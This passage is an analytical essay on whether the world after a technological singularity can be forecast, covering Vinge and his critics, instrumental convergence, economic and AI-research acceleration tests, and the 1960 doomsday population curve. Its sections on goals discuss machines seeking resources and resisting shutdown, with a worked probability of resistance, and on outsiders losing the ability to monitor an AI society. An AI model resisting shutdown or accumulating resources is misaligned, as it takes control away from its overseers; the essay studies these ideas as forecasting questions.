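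Chess makes the prediction easier, though, because the rules define both the goal and what counts as reaching it. Nobody has written down the goals of machines that don't exist yet, and even people who knew a machine's goal might not recognise the route to it. Yampolskiy quotes contributors to Arbital, a website about AI alignment, who describe agents that win by using options people didn't imagine and wouldn't understand if they glimpsed them. The contributors expect this more in human psychology, where people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another, than in chemistry, whose rules people know well.

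A spectator who is sure that Kasparov will win still can't predict most of the final position, such as how many pawns will remain, because Kasparov doesn't play to reach a particular number of pawns. Similarly, Yudkowsky's reply doesn't help the ministry predict the number of cars on its bridge, unless the machines' goals have something to do with traffic.

### Goldfish, insects and people

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the comparison with goldfish. In 1998, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Vinge reduced his claim to its mild form in his reply to these critics.

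In his comment, Hanson denied that minds stand on a single ladder, with each creature unable to understand those above it. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Theories of language, logic and computation sharply distinguish general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, from narrow ones, and people are already general. Hanson therefore expected people to understand a good deal about far more capable minds, developing new concepts if necessary. He thought the future would become gradually harder to predict, with no point where prediction suddenly became impossible. After reading Vinge's answers, he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally.

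Vinge described a superhuman that people might find fairly easy to imagine. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a person's but would draw on an enormous amount of unconscious work, so it would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People might understand it quite well and still fail to guess its next idea, because they couldn't follow the work behind it.

Predicting a mind takes more than understanding it in general, and the prediction also has to be ready in time. In 1993 Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its keepers. A keeper would need about 114 years to retrace one hour of the prisoner's thinking step by step. Hanson pointed out that groups understand things that no single member does, so a million keepers might in principle share the work. But many steps in a line of thought depend on earlier ones, so people can't work on them at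 the same time. Hanson's reply weakens the comparison with goldfish considerably, but it doesn't show that people could foresee any particular decision.

Insects can respond correctly to humans without understanding them. In the email debate of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney considered the claim that people will be to later minds as insects are to people. He argued that an insect's instincts work as a simple model of the world, and that the right test is whether this model deals with people as well as with everything else. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and some humans do try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches thrive around people. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict simple aspects of later minds without understanding the rest.

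Finney's examples favour his conclusion because they come from species that have survived. The instinct to avoid large animals took many generations to develop. It works on humans because humans resemble older dangers, but it doesn't protect a butterfly from a car windscreen. People meeting a superintelligence for the first time would have no such history to rely on, so Finney's argument works best for traits the new minds would share with familiar things, such as a need for energy.

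### What physics and mathematics rule out

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 critics, counted an event as predictable if people have grounds for giving some outcomes a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. By that standard, Nielsen found it "ridiculous" to claim that people can't make useful predictions about a world dominated by superhuman AI (quoted in Yampolskiy).

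However, someone can assign unequal probabilities without knowing anything. A person who knew nothing about traffic might give "growth", "no change" and "decline" a third each, which means giving growth one third and everything else two thirds. Nielsen's standard is useful only if evidence supports the differences, and we can test that by checking whether the forecasts beat a baseline.

Nielsen did offer evidence of that kind by describing things that no machine could do. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, which is a strong reason to think nobody can do either. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. They needed only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people may be able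 to discover further limits on future machines without any new physics. Mathematics also sets limits. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the task is to find the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. The problem has a definite answer, but mathematicians have proved that ordinary computers can't solve it efficiently in general.

Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. Nielsen's examples persuaded him that some clear goals would still be unattainable.

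People have been wrong about natural laws before, and the Arbital contributors ask why the present generation should be the first to know the true ones, given that the people of the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth. This objection is fair for phenomena that nobody has tested, but weaker for tested ones, because a new theory has to agree with the old measurements. Relativity replaced Newton's account of gravity, for example, but engineers still use Newton's equations to design bridges.

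Limits like these show that people can know something about a later world, but they help little with ordinary forecasts. Knowing that cars cannot travel faster than light would not have improved the ministry's forecast. Nielsen himself was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

### Predicting from goals and competition

Some predictions about machines' behaviour need only a few assumptions about what the machines want. Bostrom offered examples in 1998. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable. For example, if electricity sold for much less in one place than in another nearby, someone would buy it where it was cheaper and sell it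 in the other place until most of the price difference disappeared. Bostrom also thought that total unpredictability would leave people with no reason to steer events.

His most ambitious prediction was the "track hypothesis". It holds that people will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. Its advanced technology will then let it arrange the world to suit those values. A forecaster who knew which values the most influential people were likely to hold at the time could list a few possible end states and expect the world to settle into one of them.

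The hypothesis requires the creators to give the machine the values they intend, and the machine to keep those values. Bostrom thought that only a serious mistake would lead to a different outcome, but ruling out such a mistake is a large assumption. His prediction about competition also fits badly with the hypothesis, since a world with many powerful agents might never settle into the state that any one of them prefers. He also admitted that knowing a machine's values might not be enough to predict the outcome. A forecaster who knew that a machine's goal was to maximize pleasure in the universe might still be unable to work out what physical arrangement would achieve it.

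Smarter minds would likewise spread into space only if more space served their goals. Even at half the speed of light, the first probes would need more than eight years to reach the nearest star, and the ministry could learn nothing about the bridge from the probes' departure.

Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro later developed a more general argument, now known as instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with something else, as a traveller wants money for the fare. Energy, computing power and continued existence help with almost any final goal, so an intelligent agent will probably seek them. The Arbital contributors apply the idea in reverse. If people found an alien machine that efficiently collected energy and carried it along superconducting cables, they could guess that somebody had designed it for a purpose, even without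 knowing what the purpose was.

Yampolskiy expects every sufficiently intelligent agent to adopt these instrumental goals, but a small example suggests that this is too strong. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, the first leading to any of three outcomes and the second to only one. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent has a 75 per cent chance of preferring the first door. Most such agents would therefore keep their options open, but a quarter would choose the second door. These figures also depend on that even spread of favourites, so the prediction would fail if the designers had deliberately made the agent want the outcome behind the second door, such as switching off when its work is done.

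How many resources an agent will seek also depends on the size of its goal. A machine whose only goal is to win one chess game by Friday could use a faster computer, but not another galaxy, which it couldn't reach in time. So a forecaster can defend a probability that an agent will seek resources, but needs to know more about its goal to forecast how many.

Hutter reaches a similar prediction without assuming that each agent will reason its way to wanting resources. He imagines a society of software agents competing for limited computing resources. Agents that want resources tend to get more of them and spread, while the others die out. Before long, most agents want resources, whatever the first ones wanted. Suppose 1 per cent of the agents seek resources and grow in number by 10 per cent a year, while the other 99 per cent grow by 5 per cent a year. After a century, resource-seekers make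 up just over half of the population.

This mechanism works only if copies inherit the original's goals and nobody can stop the competition. Hutter describes worlds where it might fail, such as one with a single powerful government or only one mind, and he limits his further analysis to worlds shaped by evolutionary pressure. A forecaster who uses his argument has to state the same assumption.

### What people on each side could observe

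Vinge told Blaschke in an interview that the world after a singularity would be unknowable "to people on our side" of it. Hutter examines what observers on each side could see. His insiders are software minds in a virtual society, and his outsiders are biological humans who do not join it.

If the insiders keep turning a fixed amount of matter into better computers, the outsiders see the society speed up until they can't follow it. For a while they can record events and study them in slow motion, falling further behind, but eventually their recording equipment can't keep up either. Hutter thinks they could still monitor rough statistical or thermodynamic properties, presumably including the heat the computers give off. If the insiders instead build more and more computers of the same quality, the outsiders compete with them for matter and will probably lose.

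If the insiders' minds and surroundings all speed up together, the only change they notice is that the outside world appears to slow down. Hutter concludes that both insiders and outsiders might fail to recognise an intelligence explosion.

He supports his view of the outsiders with a result from information theory. A perfectly compressed message looks like random noise to anyone who can't decompress it, and the insiders would have good reasons to compress their information. But people who can't read a message can still see its effects. Someone who intercepts an encrypted order for concrete can't read it, but can see the lorries arrive. If the machines act on the physical world, people can observe what they build and how much energy they use without reading their thoughts.

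Hutter's account therefore supports forecasts of totals and rates more than forecasts of reasons. But it is a thought experiment that leaves out anything that might prevent a singularity, so it does not measure how well people could forecast even those totals.

### How much the machines would decide

The second premise, that smarter agents will decide what happens, received less attention in 1998 than the first. Nielsen doubted it, arguing that very intelligent beings may not want to run everything. He gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never stood for president. Humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. Vinge granted that people and superhumans might coexist, and suggested that the machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could travel at higher rates. He added that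 second-rate and third-rate superhumans might stay behind.

Another critic, the philosopher Max More, thought that even a dominant intelligence would have to work at the pace of others, because it would need money, cooperation and the results of experiments. Physical changes would also take time unless advanced robots already existed. Vinge, answering a similar point from the physicist Gregory Benford, thought that superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on humans.

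Neither side had evidence that could settle this. The answer matters to the ministry because its usual figures would be much more useful if people kept running their own towns.

### Sorting ten statements

A forecaster can apply these arguments by writing down statements about the later world and testing each one. If no decision by the machines could make a statement false, it follows from physical law. If some decision could, the forecaster needs a defensible assumption about goals that would make the statement likely. Without one, the statement has no support. The table sorts ten statements about a world ten years after a singularity.

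| Statement | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No radio message from Earth reaches Mars in under three minutes | Physical law | Even at its closest, Mars is slightly more than three light-minutes away |
| A computer that draws a steady gigawatt gives off about a gigawatt of heat | Physical law | Energy does not disappear |
| No machine can perfectly copy every unknown quantum state | Physical law | Quantum mechanics forbids it |
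| Nobody turns lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions | Physical law | Such reactions don't change one element into another |
| The machines try to avoid being switched off | Assumption about goals | Staying on helps with most goals, but not with a goal of obeying shutdown orders |
| The machines use more energy than they did in the first year | Assumption about goals | Most large goals benefit from energy, and competition favours agents that seek it |
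| Probes are on their way to other stars | Assumption about goals | The machines must want something that more space would provide |
| Electricity costs the machines nearly the same in neighbouring places | Assumption about goals | Several rational agents must be free to trade |
| Traffic on the bridge is 40 per cent lower than before | No support | No argument connects the machines' goals with this figure |
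| The machines enjoy human music | No support | Nothing known about goals in general makes it likely |

The first four statements come from Nielsen's reply, and people can already make them with confidence. The next four come from Bostrom, Omohundro and Hutter. Yudkowsky's reply predicts a result from a known goal, so it can support a statement here only with an assumption from one of those three. Hanson's reply gives grounds for hoping that people could understand the machines, but it doesn't predict what the machines would do. All these replies refute the claim that people can know nothing about the later world, but none provides a detailed forecast.

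The four statements about goals become forecasts only when someone gives their assumptions a probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the machines' goals do not include obeying shutdown orders. The forecaster puts the chance of resistance at 90 per cent if the goals leave out obeying these orders and at 10 per cent if they include it. The overall probability of resistance is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66 per cent. These figures are invented, but a real forecaster would have to defend all three estimates, and people who disagree could say which they would change.

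An unsupported statement may still be true, and it can move to another group. If the ministry assumes that people will still live on both banks, travel for much the same reasons as today and manage their own roads, it can use births and incomes to make a conditional forecast of traffic. That forecast would need a wide range and would apply only while those assumptions held.

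## Turn the claim into something that can be tested

Nobody can check those ten statements until ten years after a singularity, but the ministry needs its outlook now. People who expect a singularity often combine four claims, which the ministry has to separate because evidence against one may be irrelevant to the others.

| Claim | What would refute it | When |
|---|---|---|
| It will happen some day | No finite wait, only an argument that it is impossible | Perhaps never |
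| It will happen by a stated date | The date passes without it | On that date |
| Nobody can predict anything beyond it | An informative prediction, written down beforehand, comes true | Only after a singularity |
| A particular state will follow it | A different state follows | Only after a singularity |

The claim that a singularity will happen some day can be proved wrong only if it includes a date. Someone who believed it in 1965 could still believe it in 2965. It may well be true, and a singularity would confirm it, but nothing the ministry might see in the next thirty years would disprove it.

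In principle, one successful prediction would refute the strong form of the unpredictability claim, provided that it beat a simple baseline and was not a lucky guess. A person who knows nothing has an even chance of guessing whether a quantity will rise or fall, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten independent guesses right. A fair test therefore needs a list of predictions made in advance.

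The last two claims conflict, because describing the world after the singularity means making a prediction about it. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. In a talk at a conference on applied AI, Vinge (2010) argued that life after the singularity should welcome ordinary humans, who could serve as a backup if disaster struck. If the second argument is sound, the flatworm comparison is overstated.

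### Vinge's dates

Vinge gave dates in 1993 because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. A forecast that is always thirty years away can't be proved wrong, so Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

No singularity had occurred by the start of 2005, so half of the prediction has come true. It deserves little credit for that, because people who thought the whole idea was nonsense expected the same. The abstract of the same essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), also claims that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in March 2023, and it is hard to say whether the claim failed, since people can have the means to do something without doing it. The 2030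 date is a better test because it refers to an event.

Even so, Vinge didn't say how surprised he would be, and a person who would be surprised by rain tomorrow might mean a chance of one in five or one in a hundred. He later stood by 2030 in a special report by *IEEE Spectrum* (2008), but added the condition that people avoid "showstopping catastrophes". The condition is reasonable, but someone has to say beforehand which catastrophes count, or a defender could blame any recession for the delay.

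In the same article, Vinge discussed a superhuman being made up of humanity, its networks and its databases. He thought that if such a being emerged, people might still argue about whether a singularity had happened. The question might then have no agreed answer even in 2031. Two people who want to bet on the date would do better to agree on an observable event, such as an AI system designing and training a more capable successor without any human work.

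### The symptoms he listed

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, advised computing professionals not to trust any single grand projection, but to work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. Between 1993 and 2007 he listed symptoms both of an approaching singularity and of its failure to arrive.

Recent sources let us check many of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) brings together data on computing power, jobs and AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, has changed the way it writes software.

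| Symptom | Sign of | Record to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over higher- and higher-level work | Approach | Present in programming. Anthropic's staff wrote the code themselves in 2021, and its AI agents can now write and edit entire files |
| Widespread technological unemployment | Approach | Not in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, where nine in ten of over 5,000 executives reported no effect of AI on their firm's jobs or productivity in three years |
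| Radical ideas quickly become commonplace | Approach | No agreed measure |
| Programming becomes more like teaching or training | Approach | Present. Developers train AI models on data instead of writing out their rules |
| Demand for better hardware dries up | Absence | The opposite. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year |
| Large software projects fail spectacularly | Absence | Such failures occur, but they occurred in 1993 too, and nobody has an agreed count |
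| Software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power | Absence | Depends on the scale of measurement |

Hardware provides the clearest test of Vinge's account of failure, in which programmers can't make use of more powerful machines, so customers stop asking for them and manufacturers slow down. Growth in computing capacity contradicts this fall in demand, on which the rest of his account depends. It doesn't prove that individual chips are improving as fast as they used to, because companies can also buy more chips.

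The last symptom is harder to judge because the result depends on how ability is measured. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines AI models' results on many tests into one number. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. From Epoch's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. Measured by the index, ability grows with the logarithm of hardware, as Vinge expected in a world without a singularity. But the paper defines capability as the exponential of the index, which makes capability grow with about the 6.5th power of compute. Both descriptions fit the same data, so to use this symptom, a forecaster would need a scale with practical meaning, such as the value of the work a system can do.

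### Evidence that settles nothing by itself

None of these symptoms proves or refutes anything, but each can change a probability. The rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

where P means probability and the fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose the ministry gives a singularity within thirty years a 10 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then learns what coding agents can do. It thinks there was a 90 per cent chance of seeing such agents by now if a singularity is less than thirty years away, and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability rises to 25 per cent.

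Next it reads the executives' answers. It gives such answers a 50 per cent chance if a singularity is that close and an 80 per cent chance if it isn't. That ratio of 0.625 lowers the probability of a singularity that soon to about 17 per cent. The inputs are invented, and the colleague may well dispute them, but the two can now argue about five specific numbers.

The ministry should be careful not to double-count symptoms that share a cause. If it learns that engineers who use coding agents also produce more code, it shouldn't multiply by 3 again. Agents that write code well would increase output whether or not a singularity was near, so the first update already accounts for most of that evidence.

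If a claim has a date, the time that passes without the event is evidence against it. Suppose someone takes Vinge to mean that a singularity was equally likely in each of the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. By October 2026 only about four and a quarter of those years are left, so the chance of still waiting was about 16 per cent if Vinge was right, compared with 100 per cent if the singularity comes after 2030 or never. The wait so far is therefore about six times as likely if the singularity comes after 2030 or never as it is if Vinge was right. Someone who started out 95 per cent confident in Vinge's dates should now be about 76 per cent confident on this evidence alone, or higher if they always thought the later years likelier. Nobody can do this calculation for "some day", because a claim with no date doesn't specify how long a wait to expect.

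### The charge that belief rests on faith

*Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2013), by the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, argues that believers in the singularity don't have evidence of this kind. The paper places the singularity among events that are momentous, unseen and distant in time, a class that also includes the miracles of Christian doctrine. A person could rationally believe in such an event if a sound argument led to it or observations supported it. The paper finds that the case for an intelligence explosion meets neither standard and calls those who believe in it fideists, people who believe on faith, but it does not conclude that the singularity won't happen.

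Other critics have made the charge more loosely. In the *IEEE Spectrum* report, the science writer John Horgan called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. In a 2010 talk, Vinge answered this sort of criticism by saying that many different religious analogies are possible. One of his routes to the singularity, a world full of networked sensors and processors, reminded him more of animism than of any apocalypse. Eden, who co-edited the book containing the Bringsjord paper, complains that critics often attack film plots instead of scientists' hypotheses.

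Both replies have some force against Horgan, but they don't answer Bringsjord and his co-authors, who object that the evidence is missing. A belief can resemble a religion and still have good evidence behind it. Vinge's lists of symptoms are a better answer, because someone who says in advance what would count against a belief isn't holding it on faith alone. But the lists answer the charge only for people who adjust their confidence as the evidence comes in. In 2010 Vinge kept to his original dates, although about six of the 26 years they covered had passed.

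In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) similarly complained that the boldness of the idea pushes disbelief aside. Vinge replied that using trends for outright forecasts invites embarrassment, but he thought a couple of trends at least raised the possibility of a singularity. In the terms of the ministry's calculation, he was making the fairly modest claim that the likelihood ratio is above 1.

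Some sceptics' forecasts also lacked good grounds. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, told *IEEE Spectrum* that he doubted a singularity was likely for a long time, but did not know why he felt that way. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045, because brain science and AI were advancing too slowly and each advance in understanding made the next one harder. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out his premises and finds too little support to evaluate them. Evaluating them would require comparable measures of achievements and rates of progress in both fields.

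### What economists looked for

Economists have tried to find such measures in existing data. In the best-known attempt, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus asked whether rapid progress in computing was about to make the whole economy grow much faster.

The effect of faster computing on overall growth depends on how easily computing can replace other things. If computing makes up a tenth of the economy and grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest grows by 2 per cent, overall growth is 4.8 per cent. If people shift their spending towards computing until it makes up half the economy, growth reaches 16 per cent. If computing becomes so cheap that its share shrinks to a fiftieth, growth falls to about 2.6 per cent, even though computing still grows by 30 per cent a year. The same reasoning applies to production. If machines can easily replace workers, the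 owners of capital should receive a growing share of income and productivity should accelerate.

Nordhaus turned these ideas into seven tests. Two of them, including a rising share of income for capital, pointed towards a singularity, while five did not, and he concluded that it was not near. The more recent survey of executives fits his result on productivity, since they expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Cunningham and colleagues also observe that AI's measured contribution to national output is still small compared with its measured abilities. These findings are fair evidence against a singularity already spreading through the economy. They are weaker evidence about one that begins inside a few AI companies, because national accounts would show it only after other firms had put the new systems to use.

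Interest rates might give earlier warning, since they depend on what people expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed this test in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, an argument they first published in 2023. It starts from a standard formula:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1 and growth at 2 per cent, the rate is 3 per cent. If people expected growth of 10 per cent, the rate would be 11 per cent, because people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save, so the expectation of a catastrophe would push rates up too. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term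 rates were too low for investors to see much chance of either outcome soon.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. On their simple model, investors had either lowered their growth expectations or come to think extreme outcomes less likely, which is surprising after impressive AI releases. Government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks also move interest rates, so a small change is hard to interpret. A large and lasting rise in long-term real rates around the world would be more informative, but only about what investors believed.

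### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to improve how machines are made. Researchers can now look for that loop directly, although they don't agree on what to call it. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the people who wrote the Cunningham paper explain that some use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to run without people. The Cunningham paper therefore tests for self-sustaining acceleration, a narrower idea in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute.

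The test concerns algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1 per cent, growth accelerates. At exactly 1 per cent it is exponential, and below that it fades. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three parts and multiply them:

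return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is the slope of the Epoch index, which they take to be 6.5. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

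Nobody has measured that factor properly, but the paper makes a rough estimate. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that it made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, below the 15 per cent threshold, which would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4 per cent a point.

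The threshold is also uncertain. The paper cites another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But research effort may be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9 per cent estimate is therefore weak evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration has begun, and a poor guide to next year, especially as the middle factor seems to be rising.

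An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two jobs that each take an hour of computing, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that job ten times faster cuts the total from 120 minutes to 66, but however fast it becomes, the total can't fall below 60. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI could accelerate first in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. That could transform AI research while barely changing the number of cars that cross a bridge.

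The paper cites evidence on the other side. When Anthropic staff compared choices of the next step in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. He gave a date and a probability, which is more than Vinge did, but "could" raises the same difficulty as Vinge's "means".

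Anthropic tests its own models differently, by looking for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed this threshold and was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. This test can give a different answer from the Cunningham test. If coding agents doubled the pace once and it then stayed constant, they would cross Anthropic's threshold without any self-sustaining acceleration. A self-sustaining acceleration that had only just begun might be too small for Anthropic to notice.

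Outsiders can't fully repeat Anthropic's test. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside check on the company's risk report of February 2026, lists the results of internal monitoring for acceleration among the evidence that Anthropic shared but did not publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to release the figures that matter most, including how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing and how much research spending goes to people, experiments and AI labour.

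### A singularity that has supposedly begun

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. He expected systems that could work out new insights to arrive in 2026 and robots that could do tasks in the real world to arrive in 2027, and he expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. If the event horizon is the limit of what anyone can foresee, making these forecasts is inconsistent with his claim that we have already passed it.

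Altman probably meant a point of no return, which doesn't prevent prediction. In that sense, his claim about the horizon sets no future date to check, and it is hard to think of an observation in the next few years that would refute it, since a slowdown in AI could be only a pause. His forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are more useful, but they need sharper wording. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents have already advanced the state of the art on some optimisation problems, which a reader could count as a new insight or as a very thorough search. The robot forecast is also too loose, because robots were already welding cars decades before 2027. A version that two people could bet on is that, by 31 December 2027, a robot on general sale will be able to clear a dinner table without help in nine out of ten homes it has never been in before.

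## A worked test: infinite population on 13 November 2026

Few claims about a singularity include a date on which they can be checked, but one mathematical singularity was predicted for an exact day, which has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday*, a short paper in *Science*, that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and his co-authors were his students. On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people, based on the figure in the Slovenian news article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*.

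The paper predicted a singularity in population size and had nothing to do with intelligent machines. It is still a useful test because it gives a mechanism, an equation and a margin of error, which anyone can now compare with what happened.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each fly leaves fewer surviving offspring as the bottle fills, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might differ, because they can talk to one another and form coalitions. A population that cooperates closely enough is like a single player in a game against nature, and extra members make it a stronger player. On that assumption the growth rate rises as numbers rise:

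dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the number of people, t is the year, and a₀ and k are constants estimated from data. If k is very large, 1/k is nearly zero and the equation gives ordinary exponential growth. If k is 1, growth is proportional to the square of the population, which is the textbook case of finite-time blow-up.

The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow N^(−1/k) instead of N. That quantity falls by the same amount, a₀/k, every year, and a line that keeps falling at a constant rate must reach zero at some date t₀. Turning it back into a number of people gives

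N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K = (k/a₀)^k. As t approaches t₀ the bottom of the fraction shrinks to nothing and N goes to infinity.

When k is 1, the falling quantity is 1/N, so land per person also falls in a straight line. On the fitted curve, each person had about 4.9 hectares in 1960 and lost about 0.07 hectares a year, which leaves nothing after 67 years. This is why the paper says, in its best-known line, that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death".

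The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that fitted them best. They found t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.99. The estimates typically lay about 7 per cent from the curve. Because k is so close to 1, the result reduces to a rule of thumb: the population multiplied by the years left until t₀ is always about 179 billion. The population therefore doubles each time half of the remaining years have gone. (The paper prints the doubling time as 0.445 of the years left, but its own formula gives 0.50.)

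Two of the paper's arguments for trusting the date are weaker than they look. First, the authors pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That is about right in years, but on their curve the data cover fewer than five doublings of the population and the extrapolation covers infinitely many. Second, they calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, Napoleon to within 30, and they themselves to within about ten. No doomsday had occurred to check these predictions against, so the shrinking margins show only that the fitted date had become more stable, which does not make it correct.

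### The curve and the count

The middle column below shows the population the formula gives for the start of each year, using the published constants. The right-hand column shows rounded estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

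For three decades the real population was above the curve. *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), a SciTechDaily article by the historian Alan MacEachern, says that it began to fall below the curve around 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* shows it still above in 1994. The gap was so small in those years that the crossing date may depend on which population estimates one uses.

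UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reports MacEachern's judgment that the curve did better for a while than most demographers' forecasts, including in the 1970s and 1980s. Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that events would discredit the prediction faster than any before it, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), but that took more than thirty years.

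The curve's error grew quickly. Its figure was 13 per cent too high in 2000, more than three times the actual population in 2020 and nearly twelve times in 2025. The paper's 5.5-year margin of error for the date does not account for this. Moving t₀ 5.5 years later, with the other constants unchanged, still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026. Moving it ten years later gives 18 billion, more than twice the true figure.

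### Why growth stopped speeding up

The curve required the growth rate to keep rising, but the rate stopped rising almost as soon as the paper appeared. *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the rate reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, though nobody knew it then.

In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains the peak. He says population grew fast in recent centuries mainly because fewer people, especially children, died. Once nearly all children survive, further progress in medicine can save few more, so that source of growth runs out. Meanwhile people began to want smaller families, and surveys in most of the world now find that they want about two children.

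Von Foerster and colleagues had called for something very similar, a "peoplo-stat" that would control population as a thermostat controls temperature. They calculated that keeping the population steady would mean cutting the 1960 birth rate by about half. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and Ediev remarks that people evidently had such a control built in.

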